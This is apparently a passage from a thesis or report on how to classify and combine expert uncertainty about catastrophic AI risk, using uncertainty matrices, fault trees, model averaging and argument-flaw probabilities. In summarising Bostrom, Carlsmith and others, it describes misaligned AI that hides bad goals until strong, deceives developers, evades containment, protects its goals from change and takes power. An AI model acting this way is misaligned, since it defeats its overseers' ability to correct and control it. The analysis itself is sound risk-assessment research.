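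Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms they worry about most are unlikely to be existential. For them, the dispute is largely about which outcome to study. A forecaster who counts past cases has a similar problem, because someone has to decide whether a long decline counts as a bad ending. Forecasters can also treat a gradual change as an event by giving it a date. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

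The last dispute, about whether the chain is a sound form of argument, is harder to place, though parts of it fit the matrix. Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, which is uncertainty about parameters. A catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false, which is a gap in the model's structure. An analyst can also record whether premises support a conclusion jointly or separately. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun reaches the conclusion that catastrophic AI risks are manageable by three parallel routes, while Yampolskiy makes a single nested argument that nobody can control superintelligence. An analyst could draw both arguments as trees and enter the difference under model structure.

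But many sceptics doubt that any such tree is a good guide to the future, and that doubt can't be represented inside a tree. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events, like the accident records of car insurers, or a precise model, like the rules and odds of poker, and that AI risk has neither. If they are right, Carlsmith's percentages and the forecaster's count of past cases both lack a foundation. Their objection applies to every number in those matrices, so it doesn't fit in any single row.

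Of the four disputes, only the one about timing has the same location wherever it appears. The disputes about correction and about event or drift have several locations, and the dispute about chains has none.

### Can two broad categories hold the rest?

A defender of the scheme could reply that every dispute fits in a row if the analyst reads the definitions generously. Context, as Walker and colleagues define it, includes people's different views of the world, and model structure includes the possibility that none of the proposed models is adequate. The dispute about correction could then go under model structure, the one about event or drift under context, and the one about chains under either.

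This reading is legitimate, and it gives every dispute a place in the matrix. But these two rows would then contain nearly everything that divides the experts, and an official who saw a dispute labelled only "context, scenario uncertainty" would not know what to do about it. Researchers could make progress on the dispute about correction by testing AI systems and studying how companies respond to incidents. For event or drift, people would have to decide which outcomes they care about, and more data about AI would not settle that. For the dispute about chains, researchers could compare the accuracy of past forecasts from long arguments with that of forecasts from base rates.

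Broad categories do less harm in flood work, where perhaps two or three entries fall under context and everyone agrees on the rest of the model. Even there, the rows overlap. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, says in its guidance that some choices about context also show up in the data, models and outcomes.

Walker and colleagues separate a wrong question (context) from competing accounts of cause and effect (model structure), but this doesn't settle where a dispute between rival arguments belongs. Carlsmith asks what a misaligned system would do and whether people could stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how organisations come to trust a system in the first place. An analyst could fairly describe these as two different questions, which would put the dispute in the context row, or as two causal accounts of the same thing, which would put it in the model structure row.

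A defender of the matrix could make it more useful by dividing context into smaller categories, such as the boundary, the outcome and the form of argument. But to choose those categories, the analyst would first have to compare the rival arguments and find where they differ, which is most of what the classification was supposed to do.

### What "recognised ignorance" records and omits

Another defence is that an analyst does not need the location if the matrix shows how deep the uncertainty is. "Recognised ignorance", the deepest level in the matrix, seems a fair description of what is known about AI catastrophe.

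The level of uncertainty also matters for policy. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between Captain Cook, who could chart a voyage round the world years in advance, and Lewis and Clark, who explored the western United States knowing only that they would meet forks in the road. They say that very uncertain situations call for plans that work in many circumstances or are easy to change. A government that saw "recognised ignorance" in the matrix would have a reason not to base its policy on Carlsmith's 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice for different reasons. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

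The column omits what people believe. Boschetti (2020), writing about groups that manage natural resources, describes two colleagues who are each highly confident in their own recommendation. As a team they are in "complete ambiguity" because they can't agree on a joint one. If an analyst recorded "recognised ignorance" for the team, that would be true of neither colleague.

Suppose an analyst asks ten experts whether developers will correct misaligned systems in time. In one case, all ten say nobody understands the problem well enough to answer. In another, five are sure developers will succeed and five are sure they will fail. The analyst might record both cases as "recognised ignorance". But the first group needs basic research, while the second needs a test for which its two halves predict different results.

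Existential-risk forecasters look more like the second group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, many participants in the eight-week search for cruxes were humble about long-term forecasts, but the two sides' forecasts still ended more than a hundredfold apart. The single entry in the matrix does not record that information.

Norton and colleagues had already objected to a scale that runs from certainty to ignorance. People can be certain and wrong, so ignorance is different from low confidence. In the example of the ten experts, at least five of the confident ones must be mistaken, yet none would report ignorance.

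The same dispute affects the nature of the uncertainty, which the matrix records along with its location. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast an asteroid with a nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. If an analyst gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, more observation is unlikely to settle the question in the same way, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. In the matrix, this counts as a lack of knowledge. Someone who thinks the danger depends on how rival companies and governments behave under pressure would compare it to nuclear war, and might tick "variability" as well.

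### What a wrong entry costs

Analysts use location to decide which research to fund, so an entry in the wrong row can lead them to fund the wrong research. Suppose that a foundation reads only Carlsmith's argument, classifies the dispute about correction as a parameter, and funds a large study of the premise that damage grows into a permanent loss of power. Experts' estimates for this premise range from 5% to 80% before the study and from 30% to 50% after it. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the range for the chance of catastrophe shrinks by almost three quarters, from 0.6–10.3% to 3.9–6.4%.

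If half the experts reject the chain, the study has given them a more precise answer to a calculation they don't accept, even though the narrower range would look like excellent progress. Those who expect gradual harm would say that the study left out their main concern, and those who see AI as a normal technology would say that it ignored how organisations work. A minister might also wrongly take the narrower range to mean that experts now largely agree.

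The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that further investigating one group's uncertainties, whether the concerned group's or the sceptics', would in many cases not persuade the other. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on AI systems' harmful capabilities and neglects what happens once people use them. They find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers use AI. Databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which cover a biased sample.

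Each structure suggests different research. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's chain would try to provoke power-seeking behaviour in AI systems under controlled conditions. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Narayanan and Kapoor want more evidence about AI use and failures in the real world. Research budgets can cover all three, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that funding is an area where compromise is healthy. A study can also serve more than one structure. Tests of whether AI systems deceive their developers, for example, are relevant to both Carlsmith's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The foundation's study would still be useful if most of the relevant experts accepted the chain.

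Compromise is harder on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate the market and worsen the risks they expect from a normal technology. Making AI widely available would have the opposite effects. A government that mistook this dispute for a disagreement about a single probability might wait for a better estimate, then restrict AI once the estimate passed some threshold. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that could make the country less safe, however accurate the estimate was within Carlsmith's model.

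### One matrix for each model

The best answer to this criticism is that an analyst can fill in the matrix once for each rival model. Walker and colleagues ask for reasonable alternative framings, and they want people to go through the matrix again at peer review, because a team may not realise that its own model is structurally incomplete. Doing this for the dispute about correction would produce roughly the table of four placements above. The foundation would see "parameters" in one matrix, "context" in two others and a gap in the fourth, and would know that a better percentage helps only people who accept the chain.

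Jackson and colleagues similarly write that when models built on different assumptions produce different estimates, the disagreement helps to identify which structural assumptions matter most. They also report that most catastrophic-risk analysis represents this kind of uncertainty only implicitly, by describing several scenarios. A set of matrices would at least make the differences explicit. One analyst could draft all four in a few days and ask the people who hold each view to correct them.

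Carlsmith's matrix would contain "chance that damage grows into permanent loss of power", and Narayanan and Kapoor's would contain "whether organisations test systems before trusting them". Nothing in either entry shows that they belong to the same dispute, so an analyst still has to know both arguments well enough to recognise the connection and match the entries. Another analyst might match them differently.

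The matrices would also contain only what people have spelled out. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left unstated about 40% of definitions and roughly a third of their causal claims. An analyst would have to guess these or ask the speakers. Four matrices may be too few, because the concerned and the sceptical forecasters disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely.

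Even a complete set of matrices would leave out the dispute about whether long chains of premises are a sound way to argue. Comparing matrices reveals a dispute when it appears in different rows or is missing from some matrices, but this one is missing from all four.

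## Can rival models be combined into one larger model?

If each rival model has its own matrix, analysts still have to work out which entries belong to the same dispute. They could avoid this by building one larger model with each rival as a branch and filling in a single matrix for it. The choice between the rivals would then be an ordinary structural uncertainty, like doubt about whether warnings reduce flood damage.

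For the town behind the dyke, this takes one extra symbol:

y = p × D × (1 − s × w)

The switch s is 1 if warnings reduce the damage and 0 if they don't, so the combined formula contains both the plain formula and the warning formula. An analyst who is 70% sure that warnings work, and thinks working warnings prevent 40% of the damage, gets an expected damage of 0.7 × 3 million + 0.3 × 5 million = 3.6 million euros a year.

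Carlsmith's chain of premises and a count of past cases have no formula in common. But an analyst can put the switch above them, at the top of a tree, so that one branch leads to the chain and the other to the count. If X is the catastrophe and M₁ and M₂ are the models, the combined probability is

P(X) = P(M₁) × P(X | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(X | M₂)

where P(X | M₁) means the probability of X if M₁ is right. More rivals add more terms. The models can have entirely different variables, as long as they are about the same X and somebody can say how likely each one is to be right.

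### A tree with room for disagreement

The fault tree that Touzet and colleagues describe comes from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which was published in a journal in 2017. Superintelligence here means AI that is much more intelligent than people in all respects. In the tree, it causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold: AI systems can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves, somebody builds the first such system, attempts to contain it fail, its developers fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nobody can deter it.

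Barrett and Baum took the structure from the published literature, and where researchers disagreed they tried to include the disagreement in the tree. For example, the tree has separate branches for two approaches to safety. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof that a system's goals would stay safe before anyone switched it on. Others preferred to steer the system while it developed, somewhat as parents bring up a child.

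Barrett and Baum also found a way to represent doubt about the logic of the fault tree. Developers can build safety measures into a system beforehand and take further measures while it improves itself, but it is unclear whether they need both kinds. If either kind is enough, the system's goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the tree needs an "and" gate. If developers need both, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, so the tree needs an "or" gate. Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each reading a probability.

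Suppose the built-in measures fail 50% of the time and the later ones 40%, independently. The chance of unsafe goals is 20% if both must fail (the "and" reading) and 70% if one failure is enough (the "or" reading). An analyst who finds the two readings equally likely would put the chance at 45%. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in much the same way about whether catastrophe or survival requires many conditions to hold, so a gate like this could represent part of their dispute.

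The tree has no numbers, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. It also has at least six branches labelled "other", which cover possibilities such as kinds of self-improving AI that nobody has thought of. These branches make the tree formally complete, but it is hard to see what evidence an analyst could use to estimate how likely an unspecified design is.

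Barrett and Baum's tree covers only catastrophes in which an AI system improves itself, gains enough power to dominate the world and then uses that power to do great harm. It excludes cases where a society gradually loses influence to many ordinary AI systems. Barrett and Baum also assume, without committing themselves to the view, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not inherently catastrophic. Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the opposite view. Because this assumption is part of how the tree defines the outcome, a reader who rejects it cannot fix the tree by changing a probability.

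### Bostrom and Goertzel in six numbers

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had set out the dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Goertzel had criticised the book's arguments. The paper matched three of their disagreements to three of the tree's conditions.

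The disagreement about containment is over whether a system could hide bad goals. Bostrom expects that such a system could behave well while it is weak and strike once it is strong. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because sustained deception is hard. Bostrom is pessimistic about whether developers can give a system safe goals, while Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most things but not extraordinarily so. If the developers fail, Bostrom expects the system to protect whatever goals it has, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. Goertzel suggests that very intelligent minds may converge on similar values, which people might find acceptable.

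Baum and colleagues chose a probability to represent each position. They then weighted the positions by how convincing they found them:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Developers fail to give the system safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The system does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
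| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

In this form, the dispute between the two books looks like a disagreement about parameters. The two men are furthest apart, in absolute terms, on whether developers can give AI systems safe goals. Baum and colleagues point out that even a 10% chance of catastrophe would justify extensive regulation, so on this reading both men regard the danger as serious.

Baum and colleagues admit that their numbers are weak. They made the estimates with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and set the probabilities of the tree's other three conditions to 1 for convenience. If the chance that anybody builds a self-improving system were 10%, the 25% would become 2.5%.

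Their weights also depend on the date. They gave Bostrom's view of deception a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Anyone assigning weights now would have to reassess that.

Even the method of averaging depends on an assumption about structure. Averaging the two men's estimates row by row with equal weights, then multiplying the results, gives 0.26. An analyst who thinks one of the men is right about everything, but cannot tell which, would instead average their separate products, 0.51 and 0.10, to get about 0.31. Averaging row by row assumes that being right about deception does not make Bostrom any more likely to be right about values.

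The two men's practical disagreement is harder to express in the formula. Bostrom has favoured isolating the development of superintelligence from the rest of the world, while Goertzel argues that a system in contact with many people is less likely to go wrong. Isolation might make containment more likely to succeed but give the system less opportunity to learn human values. If, starting from Goertzel's numbers, strict isolation cut the chance of failed containment from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 70%, the risk would rise from 10% to 10.5%. An analyst would need to know how both probabilities depend on isolation to settle the matter, and Baum and colleagues leave that to future research.

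The translation worked as well as it did because Bostrom and Goertzel are arguing about the same scenario, in which AI systems improve themselves until they surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, do not accept that scenario. An analyst could represent their view by giving one of the conditions a low probability, but that would leave out their reason, which is that organisations control how quickly and widely they rely on AI. Baum and colleagues also assumed that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right on each point. They acknowledge that both could be wrong, and that including other positions could move the result to almost any value between 0 and 1.

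### Mapping the whole debate

A later paper, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), tries to include many more views. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the routes to highly capable systems and how quickly they might improve. Next it covers whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own, what safety research could change, and finally how people might lose control.

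The map is much broader than the fault tree. It allows for slow progress, and for high-level intelligence spread over many systems, none of which acts as an agent. It includes a long loss of control as well as a takeover.

Valentin Meyer's own project grew out of this one. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's 2025 thesis, the team built Carlsmith's chain into the software as an "inside view" and added "outside views", such as base rates for transformative technologies and the comparison with a second intelligent species. Another part of the model weighs these against each other to produce a final probability. The team therefore combined the chain and the past cases in one model, even though the two argument structures have no variables in common.

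The team made less progress on estimating probabilities. Their 2022 report presents an initial software version that can take probability estimates, which the team planned to collect from experts. The team first wanted to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same terms, so it tried out an exercise in which people sort cards with AI concepts into groups and explain their choices. If two experts understand "high-level machine intelligence" differently, the average of their forecasts for it has no clear meaning.

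Meyer's chapter estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Meyer also criticises the models for being hard to update and needing specialised software. Each represented only one worldview, so comparing worldviews meant building separate models, which is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of a single, more coherent presentation of the debate. Meyer was proposing a replacement, which is a reason to treat the criticisms with some caution.

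Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses large language models to extract the causal claims from a text and attach probabilities to them, which produces a Bayesian network. Meyer reports that this reduces weeks of work to minutes, though the extraction is imperfect and there has been little validation. Building networks this quickly would make it much easier to fill in one matrix per argument. But the networks for Carlsmith's argument and for Narayanan and Kapoor's would still have different variables, so somebody would have to weight them by how much to believe each.

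### Spread within models and between them

Once the rivals are branches of one model, analysts can calculate how much of the total uncertainty comes from the choice between them. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If model k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and μ is the weighted mean of all the models, then

total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

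The sum with σₖ² measures the spread within the models, which comes from their inputs and parameters, and the sum with (μₖ − μ)² measures the spread between the models.

Suppose the plain flood formula gives 5 million euros a year and the warning formula gives 3 million, each with a standard deviation of 1 million, and the two have equal weights. The weighted mean is 4 million. The variance within the models is 1 (in millions of euros squared) and the variance between them is also 1, so the total is 2 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.4 million. Better data on breaches and house prices could reduce the variance within the models to almost nothing, but the variance between them would remain until somebody found out whether warnings work.

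Suppose one model of AI risk gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another gives 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. These probabilities are close to the final median forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. If the models have equal weights, the within-model variance is 12.5 squared percentage points and the between-model variance is 99, so the choice of model accounts for 89% of the total. A study that halved the first model's standard deviation would reduce the total variance by only about 8%.

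This is an advantage over separate matrices, because the foundation that was going to fund a large study of one of Carlsmith's premises could see beforehand how little the study would achieve. But the result depends on weighting the models equally. If the worried model had a weight of 99%, the between-model part would be about 3.9 and the within-model part almost 25, and the study would look worth funding.

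### What the weights need

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to set such weights. The analyst starts with a prior weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability the model gave to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these rescaled values.

For instance, two engineers might disagree about whether the dyke has a 1 in 20 or a 1 in 100 chance of breaching each year. The council gives their models equal weights and then finds a fifty-year record with no breach. The probability of such a record is about 8% under the 1 in 20 model and about 61% under the 1 in 100 model. Updating on the record changes the weights to 11% and 89%, which makes the combined chance of a breach next year about 1.5%. The council can use this estimate without deciding which engineer to trust.

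The method needs models that forecast the same outcome. The two flood models do, but the AI models often don't. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe, Barrett and Baum do not, and the Forecasting Research Institute's main question covered only extinction and extreme collapse. Averaging Carlsmith's 5% with a forecaster's estimate of extinction would not give the probability of any defined outcome. An analyst could ask everyone to use one definition, but someone would have to settle the dispute about context first. People who think in terms of gradual harm or normal technology would also have to provide a probability, even though their arguments don't produce one.

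It also needs evidence on which the models disagree. Without this, the weights remain whatever the analyst thought at the start.

Finally, at least one of the models has to be reasonably good. The weights always add up to 1, so if every model is bad, the least bad one gets most of the weight as the data accumulate. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, warn of a related problem in climate science, where the diversity of models does not reflect the uncertainty about the future, let alone provide probabilities. If all the models leave out the same process, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

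An analyst can add a branch for "none of these models", but must also give that branch a probability of catastrophe. Suppose the 20% model and the 0.1% model each have a weight of 45%, and the remaining 10% goes to "neither". The two models contribute about 9 percentage points. The combined probability is therefore about 9% if catastrophe is impossible when neither model is right, and about 19% if it is certain. So a small doubt about the whole set of models can affect the result as much as the 20% model does.

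### An average of 20% and 0.1%

With the two models alone, the average depends on the weights like this:

| Weight on the 20% model | Average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% |

Unless the worried model's weight is tiny, the average is roughly that weight times the model's 20% estimate. With a weight of 10%, the average is 2.1%. Doubling the sceptical estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the average only to 2.2%, while doubling the worried model's weight raises it to 4.1%. A minister who hears that the combined risk is 2% therefore learns mainly that somebody gave the worried model a weight of about 10%.

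The concerned and the sceptics would probably choose very different weights for the rival models, so they would still disagree. It is some progress that both sides could see their dispute as one about a single number. But their choice of that number depends on everything that divides them, including how much to trust long arguments and whether the world usually changes slowly. An average risk of 10% can also mislead if taken alone, since neither group thinks the risk is 10%.

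Sometimes the exact weights don't matter. Smith and Stern suggest that climate scientists could avoid some difficulties by asking whether the probability of an outcome is below a threshold such as 0.5%, instead of what the probability is. The average of the two models of AI risk exceeds 0.5% whenever the model that gives the higher risk has a weight above about 2%. A sceptic who is 95% sure that this model is wrong would therefore still have to accept a risk of more than 0.5%. If a policy made sense at 0.5%, the two sides could agree on it despite disagreeing about nearly everything else.

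### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach the problem from a single argument. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. The reader's estimate is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. If the disaster happened, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

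One in a thousand is not a high estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

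Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory must be adequate (T), the model must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). If calculation mistakes are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 99% chance of being sound, the model 90% and the calculations 99%, the argument has an 88% chance of being sound. The argument is divided this way because the usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty misses calculation errors and failures of the theory. The matrix of Walker and colleagues has a row for technical errors but none for background theory, which an analyst would have to put under context or model structure.

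P(X | not A) is hard to estimate because the reader has to set aside the best argument about the risk. Arguments can also fail in very different ways. Ord and colleagues apply their rule to the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If the physicists who ruled this out had misplaced a decimal point, the risk would probably still be tiny, but if they had the wrong theory of black holes, the risk would be much harder to estimate. A second argument could cover these cases, but it might be flawed too, and Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

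The term can greatly affect estimates of AI risk. A sceptic might have an argument for a 0.1% risk and think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 1% were the argument flawed, the overall estimate is about 0.2%. If it would be 20%, the estimate is about 2.1%, the same as for the two models above with a 10% weight on the worried one. The rule is a weighted average of two branches, one of which has no model.

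The correction is usually largest for estimates close to 0 or 1. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises a tiny probability, because almost any alternative is higher, and that the reverse holds for a probability close to 1. If someone thought Yampolskiy's argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe would have a 50% chance in that case, his 99% would fall to about 94%. Doubt could move a middling estimate such as Carlsmith's either way.

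A second independent argument for a conclusion helps, because both would have to fail to leave the conclusion unsupported. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1%. Independence is harder to achieve in the AI debate, because people who make different arguments for the same conclusion often read one another's work and share assumptions.

The rule does have a place for a dispute missing from all four matrices, over whether a long chain of premises is a sound way to argue. Someone who doubts this can give Carlsmith's argument a low P(A), say 20%. The chain then contributes 20% of 5.1%, or about 1 percentage point. The other 80% of the weight is on P(X | not A), so the total could be anywhere between 1% and 81%. Nearly all the uncertainty is then in P(X | not A), for which nobody has an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject probabilities of this kind, might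 refuse to estimate either P(A) or P(X | not A).

Smith and Stern give a reason to respect such a refusal. They call a probability decision-relevant if either the person who holds it or the decision-maker thinks it is robust. An expert may know that a personal estimate is not robust and rationally decline to bet on it. Smith and Stern still want scientists to estimate the chance that their own view is wrong, and ideally to suggest observations that would distinguish it from the alternatives.

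### The case for many models

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their 2026 workshop that the field will need several models, and that this is good. One reason is that models serve different purposes. An official deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear around the threshold. For a choice between safety measures, it matters more that the model is right about the causes the measures act on.

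The other reason is deep uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several models with somewhat different assumptions, comparing their results and perhaps averaging them. They point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unprocessed set of forecasts. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

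Weather forecasters can combine rival models because they find out every day whether it rained. After a year they have 365 results for each place, and they can give more weight to the models that did better. Models of catastrophic AI risk have no such results, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

Waiting for evidence would do little to help us weight the models. Suppose the 20% and 0.1% models both forecast the period to 2100 and start with equal weights. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the 20% model's weight will fall only from 50% to 44%, because it gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the 0.1% model gave it 99.9%. If there is a catastrophe, the 20% model's weight will rise to 99.5%, but by then it may be too late for anyone to use that result.

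The analogy works better for the parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing components with controlled trials, such as studies of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also suggest checking whether the model's result is sensitive to doubtful parameters. This shows where errors would matter, but not whether the model is accurate. For cybercrime, modellers can compare some forecasts with recorded losses, though the records are poor.

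Rival arguments about loss of control could also gain or lose weight according to how well they predict earlier events. Suppose the worried side's model implied an 80% chance that AI systems would show a specific dangerous behaviour by 2030, and the sceptics' model implied 20%. Observing that behaviour would raise the weight on the worried side's model from 50% to 80%. However, the two sides would first have to agree on what their models predict, and even one of the best cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was expected to narrow the gap only slightly.

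Another problem with averaging is that it may understate the risk. Each model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, and people at the workshop thought many current methods may give only lower bounds. An average of lower bounds is still a lower bound, so it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

Jackson and colleagues' most useful suggestion may be to compare how the models rank possible measures. Two models can give very different estimates of a risk and still rank the measures in the same order. Suppose that in the worried model, testing AI systems before release cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and incident reporting cuts it to 15%. In the sceptical model, testing cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, and incident reporting cuts it to 0.075%. Testing cuts the risk more in both models, so it also does in their average, whatever the weights are. A government with money for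 only one of the two measures could choose testing without settling the dispute about weights.

The same method would not work for deciding how much to spend. Testing reduces risk by 10 percentage points in the worried model but by only 0.05 in the sceptical one, so an expensive programme could be worth the money in the first model but not in the second.

Agreement on a ranking can also mislead if the outcome that the models share leaves out important harms. A combined model that counts only existential catastrophes, for example, omits the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from restricting access to powerful AI. Restricting access would then lower the risk in the worried model and perhaps do nothing in the sceptical one, so it would look beneficial or harmless however the two models were weighted.

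## Can uncertainty be located in something other than a model?

A combined model needs an outcome that everyone accepts, and the people who argue about AI catastrophe do not agree on one. Several schemes avoid this requirement by locating uncertainty in something else, such as a problem, a decision, a number or an argument. The dispute over whether developers will correct dangerously misaligned AI systems in time is a good test of these schemes because it has no stable location in the uncertainty matrix.

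### A row for expert judgement

*RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003), written for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (now PBL), adapts the matrix so that the model is only one part of it. It lists context, data, model, expert judgement and outputs as the places where uncertainty can appear in "the problem configuration at hand". Structure, parameters, inputs and software are subdivisions of the model category, and outputs can be statements as well as numbers. An official could therefore judge the safety of the town behind the dyke from inspection reports, flood records and an engineer's opinion, without any formula, and still have a place in the matrix to record doubts about each.

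Expert judgement is the only category meant for people who have reasons but no formal model. PBL reserves it for contributions, usually qualitative and interpretive, that context, data and models do not fully cover. Van der Sluijs and colleagues give narratives, storylines and advice as examples. Much of what people say about correcting AI systems takes this form, including Carlsmith's account of systems that learn to hide their lies and Narayanan and Kapoor's story of the paperclip robot.

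But PBL adds that one could also view expert judgement as part of a "mental model", meaning a person's unwritten idea of how the system works. Each expert would then have a model, and these models may differ. Suppose one engineer calls the dyke safe because it is high enough, and another calls it unsafe because the soil is weak. An analyst who files both opinions under expert judgement records that they disagree but not why.

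The category also describes where a claim comes from more than what it is about. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* treats expert judgement as a way of investigating the context, the model, the parameters and the input data. In one of its examples, a study asked experts about the biggest risks of bringing back the insecticide DDT to fight malaria, which is a question about context. Experts on AI also judge how often companies test their systems, whether testing leads to repairs, and whether companies are the right thing to study. If an analyst put all these judgements in one row, it would contain nearly everything the experts disagree about.

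Other parts of the Dutch guidance help more. Van der Sluijs and colleagues added columns for how well the evidence supports an entry (weak, fair or strong) and how much the entry depends on values (small, medium or large). They also let one source of uncertainty appear in several rows, and ask analysts to mark each appearance with a letter for its importance and a number for the source. If correction were source 1, an analyst could write A1 ("crucial") under parameters in Carlsmith's matrix and C1 ("of medium importance") under context in the matrix for gradual harm. Readers could tell from the shared number that both entries belong to the same dispute. The analyst would still have to recognise the connection, but could explain it in an accompanying table.

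Before anyone fills in the matrix, van der Sluijs and colleagues also want people to describe how they see the problem. They ask where people draw its boundary, which metaphors they use, and whether they think it requires action until proven otherwise or is not a problem until proven to be one. People can answer these questions without a model. Someone who compares AI to a more intelligent species would probably give different answers from someone who compares it to electricity. Comparing their answers would quickly show that they frame the problem differently, but it would not classify the uncertainties that follow from each frame.

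### Stages of an assessment

Briggs, Sabel and Lee (2009), in *Uncertainty in epidemiology and health risk and impact assessment*, locate uncertainty in the stages of the work, where people conceptualise the problem, analyse it and communicate the results. Researchers have concentrated on the analysis, for which they have many statistical methods. Briggs and colleagues suggest that for complex systemic risks, the other two stages may hold the larger uncertainties, because both depend on the observer's point of view. They recommend involving more people in the investigation and describing some uncertainties in words.

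Every assessment has these stages, whether or not it uses a model, and the scheme lists communication separately. If the yearly chance of a breach is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one breach during a thirty-year mortgage is 26%. A buyer who hears "once in a hundred years" may well think the chance is close to zero. Carlsmith's numbers are just as easy to misread, and correcting the mistake requires no research on AI. A newspaper could report that Carlsmith sees a 40% chance of people permanently losing power to AI, when the 40% assumes that four other things have already happened and the chance of all five is about 5%.

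The stages work less well for the dispute about correction. Someone who follows Carlsmith meets it during the analysis, when estimating two numbers, whereas someone who expects gradual harm meets it while conceptualising the problem and may decide to leave it out. Its location therefore depends on whose assessment it is, just as it depended on whose model it was. An analyst who wants to divide the analysis stage further, for instance to decide whether to look for better data or a better theory, also has to say what the analysis consists of, which brings back the model or something like it.

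### The facts, the other players and the rules

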